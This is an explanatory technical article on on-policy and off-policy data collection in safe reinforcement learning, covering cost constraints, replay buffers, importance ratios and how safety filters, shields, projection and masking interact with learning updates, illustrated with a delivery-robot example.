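# On-policy and off-policy data collection for reinforcement learning under safety constraints

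## What policies, rollouts, replay buffers and safety constraints are

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical score called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to train game-playing programs, robots and the language models behind chat assistants. Safe reinforcement learning adds another number, the cost, which counts harmful events such as collisions, and sets a limit on the cost.

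Both kinds of learning need a lot of recorded experience. On-policy methods learn only from experience that the system's current behaviour has just produced. Off-policy methods can also learn from stored experience produced by older versions of the system, other controllers or people. Stored data reduces the number of new trials needed, which matters when each trial uses a physical robot, but it makes it less clear whose behaviour the safety constraint applies to.

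### States, actions and rewards

At each time step, the environment is in a state $s$, the system takes an action $a$, and the environment returns a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$. For a delivery robot, the state might be its position, speed and distance readings, the action might be a pair of wheel speeds, and the reward might be 1 for each parcel that reaches its shelf. The state must contain everything about the past that is relevant to the future (the Markov property), so if the robot's braking distance depends on its load, the state must include the load.

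The policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. In current work it is usually a neural network. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaeger and Geiger, 2023) presents its training as a generalisation of supervised learning in which the learner receives only a score for its answer to each input, instead of the right answer. The score does not need a formula. One of the paper's examples is the running time of a program, which can be measured but not differentiated.

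Running a policy in its environment and recording every step produces a rollout. One recorded step is a transition, $(s, a, r, c, s')$, where $c$ is the safety cost of that step. The return is the total reward from some step onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At the common setting of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is weighted by about 0.37, and a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 100 rather than to infinity. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over the randomness in both the policy and the environment. Many algorithms also train a critic, a second network that estimates $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. A safe learner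 often has another critic that estimates expected cost in the same way.

### What a cost limit demands

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process, which asks for

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d .$$

The goal is to earn as much reward as possible on average while keeping the average total cost at or below the cost limit $d$. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of writing a safety constraint and count this one among the most popular. They say it appeals because expected cost has the same form as expected return. The same methods can therefore estimate both, and an algorithm can combine the cost with the reward using an adjustable weight, the Lagrange multiplier.

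A policy can meet a limit on average cost and still be unsafe in some episodes. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) tests simulated walking robots that incur a cost of 1 for every step above a speed threshold, with an average limit of 5 per 1,000-step episode. A policy that speeds for exactly five steps in every episode meets that limit, and so does one that never speeds in 99 episodes and speeds for 500 steps in the hundredth. This difference hardly matters for a simulated robot's speed, but it would matter in a hospital ward. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose total energy use must stay below its battery charge before it reaches a charging station. If only the average trip has to fit within the battery charge, some drivers end up stranded, so a designer would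 rather limit the probability that a single trip exceeds the charge.

A limit on discounted cost constrains late accidents only weakly. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision at step 300 has a weight of only about 0.05 in the total. The formulation in Wachi and colleagues gives cost its own discount factor, so the value a given system uses is worth checking.

A ban on every unsafe action is much stricter. It requires $c(s_t, a_t) \le \xi$ at every step with probability 1, where $\xi$ is a per-step threshold, often zero. Wachi and colleagues associate it with planetary exploration and medical treatment, where one mistake can end the mission or kill the patient. A small enough limit on the average can come close to a ban, because the probability that a rollout contains any unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps in it. If that expected number (undiscounted) is at most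 0.01, then at most one rollout in a hundred contains an unsafe step. Checking so small a limit takes a lot of data. If exactly one rollout in a hundred is unsafe, a sample of a hundred rollouts will show no unsafe steps about 37% of the time.

Either constraint can apply only to the final policy or to every policy used during training as well. Crashes during training may be acceptable for a robot that learns in simulation, but not for one that learns on a factory floor. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies constraints that must hold almost surely, even during training. Li and colleagues constrain average cost instead, but apply the same limit $d$ to data collection and testing. They remark that on-policy methods naturally meet the limit in both phases, while off-policy methods do not.

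An on-policy method collects data with the same policy whose cost it constrains. An off-policy method can constrain the cost of the target policy it is learning while a separate behaviour policy, which may take more risks, chooses the actions. In on-policy learning, the cost in training is therefore the same as the cost under constraint, but an untrained robot can still exceed the limit $d$ for thousands of steps.

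### The life of a transition

Suppose the delivery robot reaches a doorway, where its policy assigns probability 0.20 to turning left. It turns left and clips a box, producing one transition with a cost of 1. The algorithm determines what happens to that transition next.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, is the on-policy example that recurs in the sections ahead. It learns by making actions that turned out better than expected more probable and the others less probable, in small steps. In one iteration:

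1. Several copies of the current policy run in parallel for a fixed number of steps. With 8 copies and 256 steps each (an illustrative size), the batch holds 2,048 transitions, the doorway among them.
2. The algorithm computes an advantage for each transition, an estimate of how much better the action did than the policy's average in that state.
3. It makes several passes over the batch in small portions. Ten passes in portions of 64 give 320 updates, and the doorway transition takes part in ten of them.
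4. It throws the batch away and starts again with the updated policy.

The doorway incident has then left its mark on the network's weights and exists nowhere else.

Soft actor-critic (SAC), the off-policy example, comes from Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*. It trains a critic on stored transitions and shifts the policy towards actions that the critic rates highly, with a bonus for keeping the policy random. Here the doorway transition goes into a replay buffer, a large store of past transitions. At every update the algorithm draws a random batch from the store and, for each transition in it, computes a target for the critic:

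$$y = r + \gamma \big[\, Q(s', \tilde a') - \alpha \log \pi(\tilde a' \mid s') \,\big], \qquad \tilde a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s').$$

The term with $\alpha$ is the bonus for randomness. *Soft Actor-Critic with Beta Policy via Implicit Reparameterization Gradients* (2024) explains that the reward and the next state come from the buffer, but the next action $\tilde a'$ is a new draw from the current policy. This redraw makes old data usable, because the robot's next action is the only part that changes with the policy. The recorded $r$ and $s'$ depended only on the state and the action, so they remain correct however much the policy has changed since. This assumes that the recorded $a$ is the action the robot carried out, which is no longer certain once a safety filter changes actions before they reach the motors.

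A replay buffer lets an algorithm reuse each transition many times. *Reinforcement learning-based dynamic cleaning scheduling framework for solar energy system* (2026) applies SAC to the cleaning of solar panels, with a buffer of 100,000 transitions and batches of 256. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (2022) gives a typical schedule for SAC, with 10,000 initial steps to fill the buffer and then training at every environment step. If we combine these settings and assume one update per step, a full buffer that drops its oldest entry first keeps each transition for 100,000 updates. Each update has about a 256 in 100,000 chance of picking a given transition, so the average transition is used about 256 times, compared with ten in the PPO example. By the time a transition is dropped, the policy that collected it is 100,000 updates out of date.

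The main argument for off-policy learning is that it can reuse past data. Haarnoja and colleagues attribute part of the poor sample efficiency of deep reinforcement learning to on-policy methods, which have to keep collecting new data. They also concede that on-policy training tends to be more stable, and that off-policy learning with large neural networks has a history of failing to converge.

### Q-learning and Sarsa at the edge of a cliff

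Two older algorithms show the difference between the approaches in a single line of algebra. Both keep a table of values $Q(s,a)$ and correct one entry after every step, with a step size $\eta$:

$$\text{Sarsa:} \quad Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\, r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\big]$$

$$\text{Q-learning:} \quad Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\, r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b) - Q(s,a) \,\big]$$

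In Sarsa, $a'$ is the action the learner actually takes next, even if that action is exploratory. Sarsa is therefore on-policy, because it learns the value of the policy it currently follows. Q-learning uses the action $b$ with the highest estimated value, whether or not the learner takes it, so it learns the value of a policy that never explores even though the learner follows one that does.

The standard textbook illustration is cliff walking, which takes place on a grid of four rows and twelve columns. The start is the bottom-left corner, the goal is the bottom-right corner, and the ten cells between them are a cliff. Each step earns −1, except that a step into the cliff earns −100 and sends the learner back to the start. Rewards are not discounted ($\gamma = 1$). The learner takes the action it currently rates best 90% of the time and picks one of the four directions at random the other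 10%, so it moves in any particular wrong direction with probability 0.025.

The shortest route runs right along the edge and takes 13 steps. In the cell on this route with five steps left to go, the action values under perfect play are −5 for right, −7 for up, −7 for left and −113 for down (the fall, then 13 steps from the start). When the learner steps into this cell, Q-learning's target for that step is always −1 − 5 = −6. Sarsa's target depends on the next action. It is −6 on 92.5% of visits, −8 on 5%, and −114 on the 2.5% of visits when a random move goes over the edge. The average is −8.8, almost 3 points lower than Q-learning's target. The edge route passes through ten cells with a drop below them, and the route along the top row is only 4 steps longer.

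So Q-learning learns the path along the edge, and Sarsa learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid. The edge path is best for a learner that never explores. But Q-learning explores during training, with a 2.5% chance of falling at each cell along the edge, so it falls on roughly 22% of its crossings. Its total reward during training is therefore worse than Sarsa's, even though its values describe the better policy. If the exploration rate shrinks gradually to zero, both algorithms end up on the edge path.

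A test after training, with exploration switched off, would favor Q-learning, which takes 13 steps rather than 17. The falls appear only in the training record. Q-learning would therefore meet a safety limit that applies only to the finished policy, but not one that applies during training.

Off-policy methods can account for their own exploration. SAC draws the next action in its target from its current, random policy, so its critic accounts for that policy's randomness much as Sarsa does, even though the transitions come from older policies. The difference in the cliff example comes from which policy supplies the next action in the target. SAC's critic does not account for any exploration that an engineer adds on top of the policy.

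### Offline data and slightly old data

Offline learning is the special case of off-policy learning in which data collection stops before training starts. SAC and Q-learning in the forms above are off-policy but online, because they keep acting and collecting new transitions as they train. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the safe offline problem as using a static dataset of rollouts from a behaviour policy to find a policy that maximises expected return while keeping expected total cost under a threshold. Typical datasets are logs from human drivers or from a hand-written controller. Offline training cannot cause an accident, because the learner takes no actions, so any limit on cost during training is trivially satisfied. However, the learner also cannot try its new policy to check whether the estimated cost was right.

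At the other end, PPO is not perfectly on-policy either. Haarnoja and colleagues list it among the methods that need new samples for each gradient step, which overstates the matter, since Schulman and colleagues designed PPO precisely so that it could take many steps on one batch. After the first of those steps the policy is no longer the one that collected the data. PPO keeps track of the gap with the ratio

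$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)},$$

which is an importance ratio: the target policy's probability of an action divided by the behaviour policy's probability of it. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) does call the collecting policy the "behavior policy" here, in the middle of describing an on-policy algorithm.

At the start of the passes, $\rho$ is 1 everywhere. Suppose the batch also contains a good left turn, and after some updates its probability has risen from 0.20 to 0.26, so that $\rho = 1.3$. PPO clips the ratio at $1 + \epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ typically 0.2, so the objective stops increasing once the ratio for that turn passes 1.2. For a turn with a negative advantage, the clip does not apply at 1.3, so updates can still lower its probability.

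Without this precaution, even the few passes are enough to do damage. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, with three random seeds each, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The version with clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82. The version without clipping or any other penalty scored −0.39, worse than the random policy, although the score was negative only because of one task, the running "half cheetah".

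## Where a safety correction can enter training

PPO needs its clip because the data for each update come from a policy a few steps older than the current one. A safety correction can immediately create a much larger mismatch between the data and the policy. If a filter slows the delivery robot whenever its policy selects a high speed in a doorway, the robot's actions differ from the policy's choices even in a rollout that has just finished. This can spoil learning if the update rule is correct only when the current policy chose the recorded actions. Other rules work whichever policy chose them.

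### What each update assumes about the data

PPO and its relatives estimate the policy gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters $\theta$ raises the expected return $J$ fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^\pi,\; a \sim \pi}\big[\, \Psi(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \,\big]$$

Here $d^\pi$ is the distribution of states that the current policy visits, and $\Psi$ is a score for the action, such as the return that followed it or its advantage. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction that makes the recorded action more probable, so the update shifts the policy towards high-scoring actions and away from low-scoring ones.

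A policy-gradient estimate needs the policy's own actions, as a single state shows. The expected return there is $\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a)$, and its gradient is $\sum_a \nabla\pi(a)\,Q(a)$. Since $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, this equals $\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a)$. The learner averages $Q(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a)$ over its visits to the state without multiplying by $\pi(a)$, because the policy already takes action $a$ on a fraction $\pi(a)$ of those visits. If something else chose the actions, the fractions would be wrong and the average would no longer be the gradient of the expected return.

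A baseline is a constant $b$, such as the average return in a state, that is subtracted from every score. With on-policy data, subtracting it does not change the average update, because it contributes $\sum_a \pi(a)\,b\,\nabla\log\pi(a) = b\,\nabla\sum_a \pi(a)$, which is zero since the probabilities always sum to 1. Whether the rewards are all negative or all positive therefore makes no difference on average with on-policy data, but it can make a large difference when the actions come from another policy.

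The off-policy critic learns from a different quantity. Without SAC's bonus for randomness, its target is

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', \tilde a'), \qquad \tilde a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s').$$

This target estimates the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Because the learner redraws the next action, the target does not depend on which policy chose $a$. The behaviour policy still affects how often the critic updates its value for that pair. In a table of values, these frequencies do no harm as long as every pair keeps coming up. With a neural network they matter somewhat, because the network fits common pairs best.

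The policy update in an off-policy method also ignores the recorded action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) gives the update for a deterministic policy, which always chooses the same action in a given state. This update takes only the state from storage. It uses the critic to calculate how the value would change if the policy's current action in that state changed slightly, then adjusts the policy to increase the value.

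Kangin and Pugeault (2019), in *On-Policy Trust Region Policy Optimisation with Replay Buffers*, point out that an on-policy method has to include any exploration in the policy itself. A safety filter raises the same problem as exploration noise, since both can change the network's action before it reaches the motors.

Markgraf and colleagues compare two consistent ways for an on-policy learner to handle the filter. If the learner treats the filter as part of the environment, the record must contain the requested action, "fast", even though the robot then moves slowly. If it treats the filter as part of the policy, the record must contain the executed action, and the update must use the probabilities after filtering. The error comes from mixing the two approaches by recording the executed action but using the unfiltered probabilities in the update.

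### Importance ratios and the actions they need

When the data come from a behaviour policy $\mu$ instead of the target policy $\pi$, the learner can sometimes restore the right fractions by multiplying each sample by its importance ratio $\rho = \pi(a \mid s)/\mu(a \mid s)$:

$$\sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\mu(a \mid s)}\, f(a) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, f(a)$$

An action counts double if the behaviour policy takes it half as often as the target policy would. This weighting cancels the difference between the two policies only if $\mu(a \mid s) > 0$ wherever $\pi(a \mid s) > 0$, meaning that the behaviour policy must sometimes try every action the target policy may take. This requirement is often called coverage.

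*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) points out a problem with the common practice of placing a shield, or safety filter, after a policy-gradient learner. The learner looks on-policy, but it is off-policy because the shielded policy collects the data while the update changes the unshielded one. If the shield always blocks some action, the data also lack coverage of that action. The paper cites earlier work in which such learners ended up with suboptimal policies even though the shield had perfect safety information.

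Their remedy is to change the target policy. They update the shielded policy itself, whose probabilities are

$$\pi^+(a \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)}{\sum_b P(\text{safe} \mid s,b)\,\pi(b \mid s)}\;\pi(a \mid s).$$

The same policy then collects the data and learns from it, so the ratio is 1 everywhere. Coverage holds because the target policy no longer includes the blocked actions. Yang and colleagues prove convergence to an optimal safe policy when the safety information is perfect. The formula requires a differentiable shield, which rules out one that rejects proposals until it gets a safe one.

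When safety information is uncertain, the formula makes unsafe actions less likely but does not rule them out. In Yang and colleagues' driving example, there is an 80% chance of an obstacle ahead and a 90% chance of crashing into it if the car accelerates, so accelerating is safe with probability 0.28. If the original policy accelerates with probability 0.9 and otherwise does something entirely safe, the shielded policy still accelerates with probability 0.72. The researchers therefore add a separate term to the update that penalises the remaining risk.

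### Seven places for a correction

A safety correction can be applied at any stage from the policy's choice of an action to the setting of the weight on cost relative to reward. In the table, "open" means that the update remains valid after the correction without importance ratios.

| Place | What the correction does | With on-policy learning | With off-policy learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Removes unsafe actions from the policy's options | Open, if the update uses the probabilities over the remaining options | Open, if the critic target draws its next action from the same options |
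| Executed action | A filter or a person replaces the proposal | Open, if the record keeps the proposal | Open |
| Recorded action | Stores the executed action in place of the proposal | Open only with reweighting, which fails for actions the filter always blocks | Open |
| Sampling of data | Uses some transitions more often than others | Open only with reweighting | Open if the selection depends on state and action; open only with reweighting if it depends on the outcome |
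| Cost estimate | Raises the predicted cost to allow for error | Open, and fresh rollouts can check it | Open, but stored data give a weaker check |
| Policy update | Shrinks or redirects a step that would exceed the cost limit | Open | Open through the critic; open only with reweighting if it uses recorded total costs |
| Lagrange multiplier | Raises the weight on cost when cost exceeds the limit | Open | Open through the critic; open only with reweighting if it uses recorded total costs |

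Engineers usually correct the proposed action with a mask, which sets the probability of every unsafe action to zero and rescales the rest. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) gives the formula, which is the shielded policy above with every safety probability equal to 0 or 1. If a robot's policy assigns 0.90 to moving fast, 0.06 to moving slowly and 0.04 to stopping, a mask that forbids moving fast raises the other two probabilities to 0.60 and 0.40. The learner has to use these rescaled probabilities in its gradient. The preference for moving fast then has no effect on the update, which compares moving slowly and stopping by their returns. If the code still uses 0.06 and 0.04, every recorded action also changes the preference for moving fast, even though the robot never moved fast.

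*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) states that an on-policy learner must store the action it proposed. An off-policy learner may do the same, or it may treat the filter as an expert and store the action the filter executed. One reason to store the executed action in a long-lived buffer is that the record stays true when the filter changes. Suppose the learner proposes "fast" at a doorway and the filter changes it to "slow". A record that "slow" led to a slow passage remains true, but a record that "fast" led to a slow passage will contradict newer records if an engineer later loosens the filter for wide doorways.

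In the sampling row, the effect on the critic depends on how transitions are selected. Replaying doorway transitions more often than corridor transitions leaves each critic target unbiased, but replaying accidents more often biases the targets because it selects transitions by outcome. Suppose an action ends harmlessly and scores 0 90% of the time, and scores −10 the other 10%, so its true value is −1. If the learner is five times as likely to replay each bad outcome as each harmless one, it learns a value of about −3.6. *Replay For Safety* (2021) deliberately replays bad outcomes more often to produce a more cautious policy. This can be useful, but the critic's output is then no longer a reliable forecast.

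In the cost, policy and multiplier rows, the problem is whose cost the learner measures. A typical rule for the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_c - d)\big),$$

where $\hat J_c$ is the estimated expected total cost, $d$ the cost limit and $\eta$ a step size. Suppose the limit is 5, the current policy costs 4 per episode, and the older policies in the buffer averaged 12. With a step size of 0.01, fresh rollouts lower the multiplier by 0.01, while the buffer's average raises it by 0.07 and makes an already safe policy more cautious still. Later in training the error can go the other way, if the policy becomes reckless while the buffer is still full of careful episodes. Li and colleagues attribute the dominance of on-policy methods in safe reinforcement learning to this shared policy, because each update can then enforce the limit directly.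 An off-policy method can ask its cost critic about the current policy instead, but then it depends on an estimate that tends to be too low.

### A filter that turns fast into slow

The smallest example that shows these effects has one state and two actions. The robot stands at a doorway, and its policy proposes fast with probability 0.9 and slow with probability 0.1. A filter replaces every fast action with slow. Going through slowly ends the episode with a return of −1 for the time lost.

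Let $\theta$ be the policy's preference for fast over slow, with $\pi(\text{fast}) = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. When $\pi(\text{fast}) = 0.9$, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to $\theta$ is $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$ for fast and $-0.9$ for slow. Increasing $\theta$ makes fast more probable.

**(a) The learner records the proposal.** Both actions now lead to a return of −1, since the robot goes slowly either way. The average update is

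$$0.9 \times 0.1 \times (-1) + 0.1 \times (-0.9) \times (-1) = 0.$$

The average update is correctly zero, because with the filter in place the return is the same whether the policy proposes fast or slow. Individual updates still move the policy, by −0.1 when it proposes fast and +0.9 when it proposes slow, but they have no consistent direction. Markgraf and colleagues use the term "action aliasing" for this situation, in which several proposals lead to the same executed action and so earn the same return. The robot is safe as long as the filter works, but without it the robot would drive fast through nine doorways in ten.

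*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) studies filters that replace an unsafe continuous action with the nearest safe one. The paper derives a gradient for the filtered policy that omits the directions the constraint blocks. For example, if a robot's policy outputs a turn rate and a speed of 1.5 metres per second when the limit is 1, the gradient can still adjust the turn rate but provides no signal to lower the speed.

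**(b) The learner records slow, but uses the unfiltered probabilities.** Every transition now contains slow with a return of −1. In a plain policy gradient without a baseline, the update is

$$-0.9 \times (-1) = +0.9,$$

which pushes towards the action that the filter blocks. The learner saw slow do badly and made it less probable. In on-policy data, the fast proposals would have balanced this, but they are missing from the record. With a step size of 1, three such updates take the probability of fast from 0.90 to above 0.99.

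If the designer adds 2 to the reward, so that the return is +1, the same data give an update of −0.9 and the policy learns to go slowly. The direction of learning therefore depends on where the designer put the zero of the reward scale. A baseline of exactly −1 would remove the update, but in practice the baseline is an estimate, and its error determines the direction of the update. A baseline of −0.8 leaves an update of +0.18, towards going fast, and a baseline of −1.2 leaves one of −0.18, towards going slowly.

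A related bug is easy to check for in PPO, because the importance ratio should be exactly 1 before the first update on a new batch. If the code stores "slow" as the action but keeps the probability it computed for the "fast" proposal, the ratio starts at $0.1/0.9$, or about 0.11.

**(c) The learner records the proposal and subtracts a penalty of 1 from the return whenever the policy proposed fast.** The return after fast is now −2, and the average update is

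$$0.9 \times 0.1 \times (-2) + 0.1 \times (-0.9) \times (-1) = -0.09.$$

On average, the update lowers the probability of fast, which is the right direction. No baseline can reverse this average effect, because the recorded actions come from the policy being updated. The update is small at first because the policy seldom selects slow. With a step size of 1, repeated average updates bring the probability of fast below one half after 14 updates and below 0.1 after 27.

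In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) say that a proposal the shield replaced can either receive the reward of the executed action, as in (a), or be punished, as in (c). They require the shield to stay on after training in both cases, because (a) does not teach the policy to avoid the blocked action, and (c) does but cannot guarantee that the policy never proposes it. In the example, the policy trained under (c) still proposes the blocked action almost one time in ten after 27 updates.

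**(d) The learner records slow and tries to correct the data with importance ratios.** The behaviour policy, including the filter, always takes slow, so slow has a ratio of $0.1/1 = 0.1$. Fast would need a ratio of $0.9/0$, which is undefined. Suppose the designer wants to estimate the policy's expected reward without its filter. If driving fast ends in a crash worth −10, the true value is $0.9 \times (-10) + 0.1 \times (-1) = -9.1$. If driving fast is harmless and earns +5, the true value is 4.4. The reweighted estimate is $0.1 \times (-1) = -0.1$ in both cases because the data contain no fast transitions.

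This failure is detectable from the ratios. They average 1 over a large sample when coverage is full, but here they average 0.1, so 90% of the policy's behaviour is missing from the data. Reweighting does not fix the gradient either, because it shrinks the push in (b) from +0.9 to +0.09 but leaves it pointing towards fast.

A filter that let through 5% of the fast proposals would restore coverage. The robot would then drive fast on 4.5% of its visits, and each of those visits would have a ratio of 20. The estimate would be right on average but very noisy, with 1,000 visits giving roughly as much information as 55 visits by the unfiltered policy. Over those 1,000 visits, the robot would also drive fast through the doorway about 45 times, which the filter was meant to prevent.

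**(e) A Q-learner records the executed action.** Its table starts at zero. Each visit moves the value of slow towards its correct value of −1, but the value of fast stays at 0 because no transition updates it. (A neural network would instead guess the value of fast from similar states and actions.) Since 0 is higher than −1, the greedy choice is still fast, so the learned values alone do not give a safe policy.

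The untrained value can also make other values wrong. If a second, identical doorway follows the first and there is no discounting, going slowly through both has a value of −2. But Q-learning's target at the first doorway is −1 plus the highest value at the second, which is the untrained 0 for going fast, so the target is −1. If the maximum covers only the actions that the filter allows, the target is $-1 + (-1) = -2$, which is correct. Krasowski and colleagues include this restricted maximum in the Q-learning update. SAC must likewise pass its newly drawn next action through the filter before the critic evaluates it.

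Gros and colleagues prove that this restriction is enough when the values are right for all safe actions. The best safe policy then picks the safe action with the highest value. Picking the best action overall and then moving it to the nearest safe one can miss the best safe action. Suppose the critic values speeds of 1, 2 and 3 metres per second at 5, 2 and 10, and the speed limit is 2. The nearest safe speed to 3 is 2, but the best safe speed is 1. The value of 10 may also be wrong, since the robot has never driven at that speed. With a small table of values, the restricted choice is easy to make. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this choice with Q-learning and a shield, picking the allowed action with the highest learned value.

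### States that the new policy will visit

So far the example has had only one or two doorways, which hides a limit on what off-policy learning can do with old data. The critic target copes with actions from another policy, but the states in the buffer are still the states that the old policies visited. Kangin and Pugeault make this explicit by giving each stored policy $\pi_n$ its own weighting over states,

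$$w_n(s) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s \mid \pi_n),$$

which adds up the chances of finding $\pi_n$ in state $s$ at each time step, with later steps counting for less. Small differences between policies add up along a rollout. If a new policy has a 1% chance of departing from the old one at each step, only about 37% of its 100-step rollouts stay on the old path to the end.

The missing states are often the ones that matter most for safety. A buffer collected behind the slow filter contains no states in which the robot is approaching a box at speed. A policy that has learned to go faster will reach those states, where the cost critic can only extrapolate. In principle, importance ratios could correct the state distribution too, but the learner would have to multiply the ratios of all the earlier steps in the rollout, and the variance of such products grows quickly with the number of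 steps.

Some safety records, unlike single transitions, also go out of date when the policy changes. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) trains a model to predict how many steps remain before the next costly event, as a measure of how close a state is to danger. That number depends on every action the robot takes in between, so a record of "12 steps to collision" describes the policy in use at the time. A better policy might pass through the same state without colliding. The paper therefore trains the model on recent past experience, kept in a fixed-size buffer that drops its oldest entries first, and adds such a buffer even to on-policy algorithms.

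The size of that buffer is a compromise between having more collisions and having recent ones. If the robot collides once every 10,000 steps, a buffer of 100,000 transitions contains about ten collisions, most of them from earlier versions of the policy, while a buffer of the latest 10,000 contains about one.

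## Changing unsafe actions and choosing which action to record

An engineer who adds a safety filter to a training run has to decide what the robot does when its policy proposes an unsafe action, and whether to record the proposed action or its substitute. These choices interact because a substitute far from the proposed action can disrupt learning in cases where a closer one would not.

### What the filter has to check

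Krasowski and colleagues write the filter's check as a function $\varphi(s,a)$, which equals 1 if the filter can verify that action $a$ is safe in state $s$ and 0 otherwise. The check may reject a safe action, but it must never accept an unsafe one. If it rejects too many safe actions, however, the agent may be unable to do its task. For example, a car will never leave the side of the road if its filter can verify only that standing still is safe.

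A safety check has to look more than one step ahead. A robot half a metre from a wall has not hit anything yet, but if it needs a metre to stop at its current speed, every action open to it ends in a collision. The check therefore allows an action only if every state it could lead to has a verified action of its own. A robot that starts in a verified state then always has a safe action available. This guarantee requires a model that covers every disturbance the robot may meet and sensors whose errors stay within known bounds.

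Engineers often run the check with a control barrier function, a number $h(s)$ that is positive in safe states and reaches zero at the edge of the safe region. In the form that appears in Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, each action has to satisfy

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(s_t), \qquad 0 < \eta \le 1 .$$

Suppose $h$ is the distance to a wall and $\eta = 0.3$. A robot 1 metre from the wall may then get no closer than 0.7 metres after one step and 0.49 metres after two. A smaller $\eta$ makes the filter intervene earlier.

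The main alternative is model predictive control, which searches for a short plan that ends in a state where a known controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely. If the search succeeds, the robot takes the first action of the plan. If the search at the next step fails, the robot follows the rest of the old plan.

### Replacement, projection and masking

Replacement discards an unsafe proposal and executes a safe action that has nothing to do with it:

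$$a^{\text{exec}} = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } \varphi(s,a) = 1 \\ \psi(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The replacement function $\psi$ either draws a random action from the verified set or calls a failsafe controller, such as an emergency brake. A failsafe controller needs only one safe action per state, so it is often the only option when computing the whole verified set would take too long.

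Projection executes the verified action closest to the proposal:

$$a^{\text{exec}} = \arg\min_{\hat a}\; \mathrm{dist}(a, \hat a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \varphi(s, \hat a) = 1 .$$

Projection replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. If distance is measured in a straight line and the constraints are linear in the action, this is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve quickly. Projection mostly suits continuous actions, because it is hard to define the nearest alternative to a discrete action such as "open the gripper".

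Masking, the correction to the proposed action described earlier, takes the unsafe actions away before the policy chooses and rescales the remaining probabilities. With continuous actions, the rescaling requires an integral over the safe set, which is awkward unless the set has a simple shape. Krasowski and colleagues propose squeezing the whole action range linearly onto the safe range instead:

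$$a^{\text{exec}} = (a - a_{\min})\,\frac{a^{\text{safe}}_{\max} - a^{\text{safe}}_{\min}}{a_{\max} - a_{\min}} + a^{\text{safe}}_{\min} .$$

Both ranges must be boxes with the same centre. An engineer whose safe set has another shape must trim it to a box, which excludes some safe actions.

Suppose the delivery robot is in a narrow corridor. Its turn rate can be anything from −3 to 3 radians per second, but only −0.5 to 0.5 is safe here. The policy draws its proposal from a normal distribution with mean 0.75 and standard deviation 0.5, so about 70% of proposals are unsafe, nearly all of them above 0.5.

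| Method | What the robot executes |
|---|---|
| Projection | Exactly 0.5 on 69% of steps, exactly −0.5 on 0.6%, the proposal on the other 30% |
| Replacement, random | The proposal on 30% of steps, a uniformly random safe turn on 70% |
| Replacement, failsafe (drive straight) | The proposal on 30% of steps, exactly 0 on 70% |
| Masking, renormalised | The normal curve cut off at −0.5 and 0.5, and 3.3 times as high in between |
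| Masking, rescaled | A narrower normal curve, with mean 0.125 and standard deviation 0.083 |

Projection maps every proposal beyond 0.5, whether 0.51 or 2.9, to the boundary at 0.5, because that is the nearest safe action. The robot therefore explores the boundary of the safe set far more than its interior. Krasowski and colleagues observed two side effects. An action on the boundary often leaves a small safe set for the next step, so a few unsafe proposals in a row can leave the robot with almost no safe actions. Small numerical errors can also make a boundary action unsafe or leave the optimisation problem without a solution. They suggest projecting to a point inside the boundary, with a margin that the system learns.

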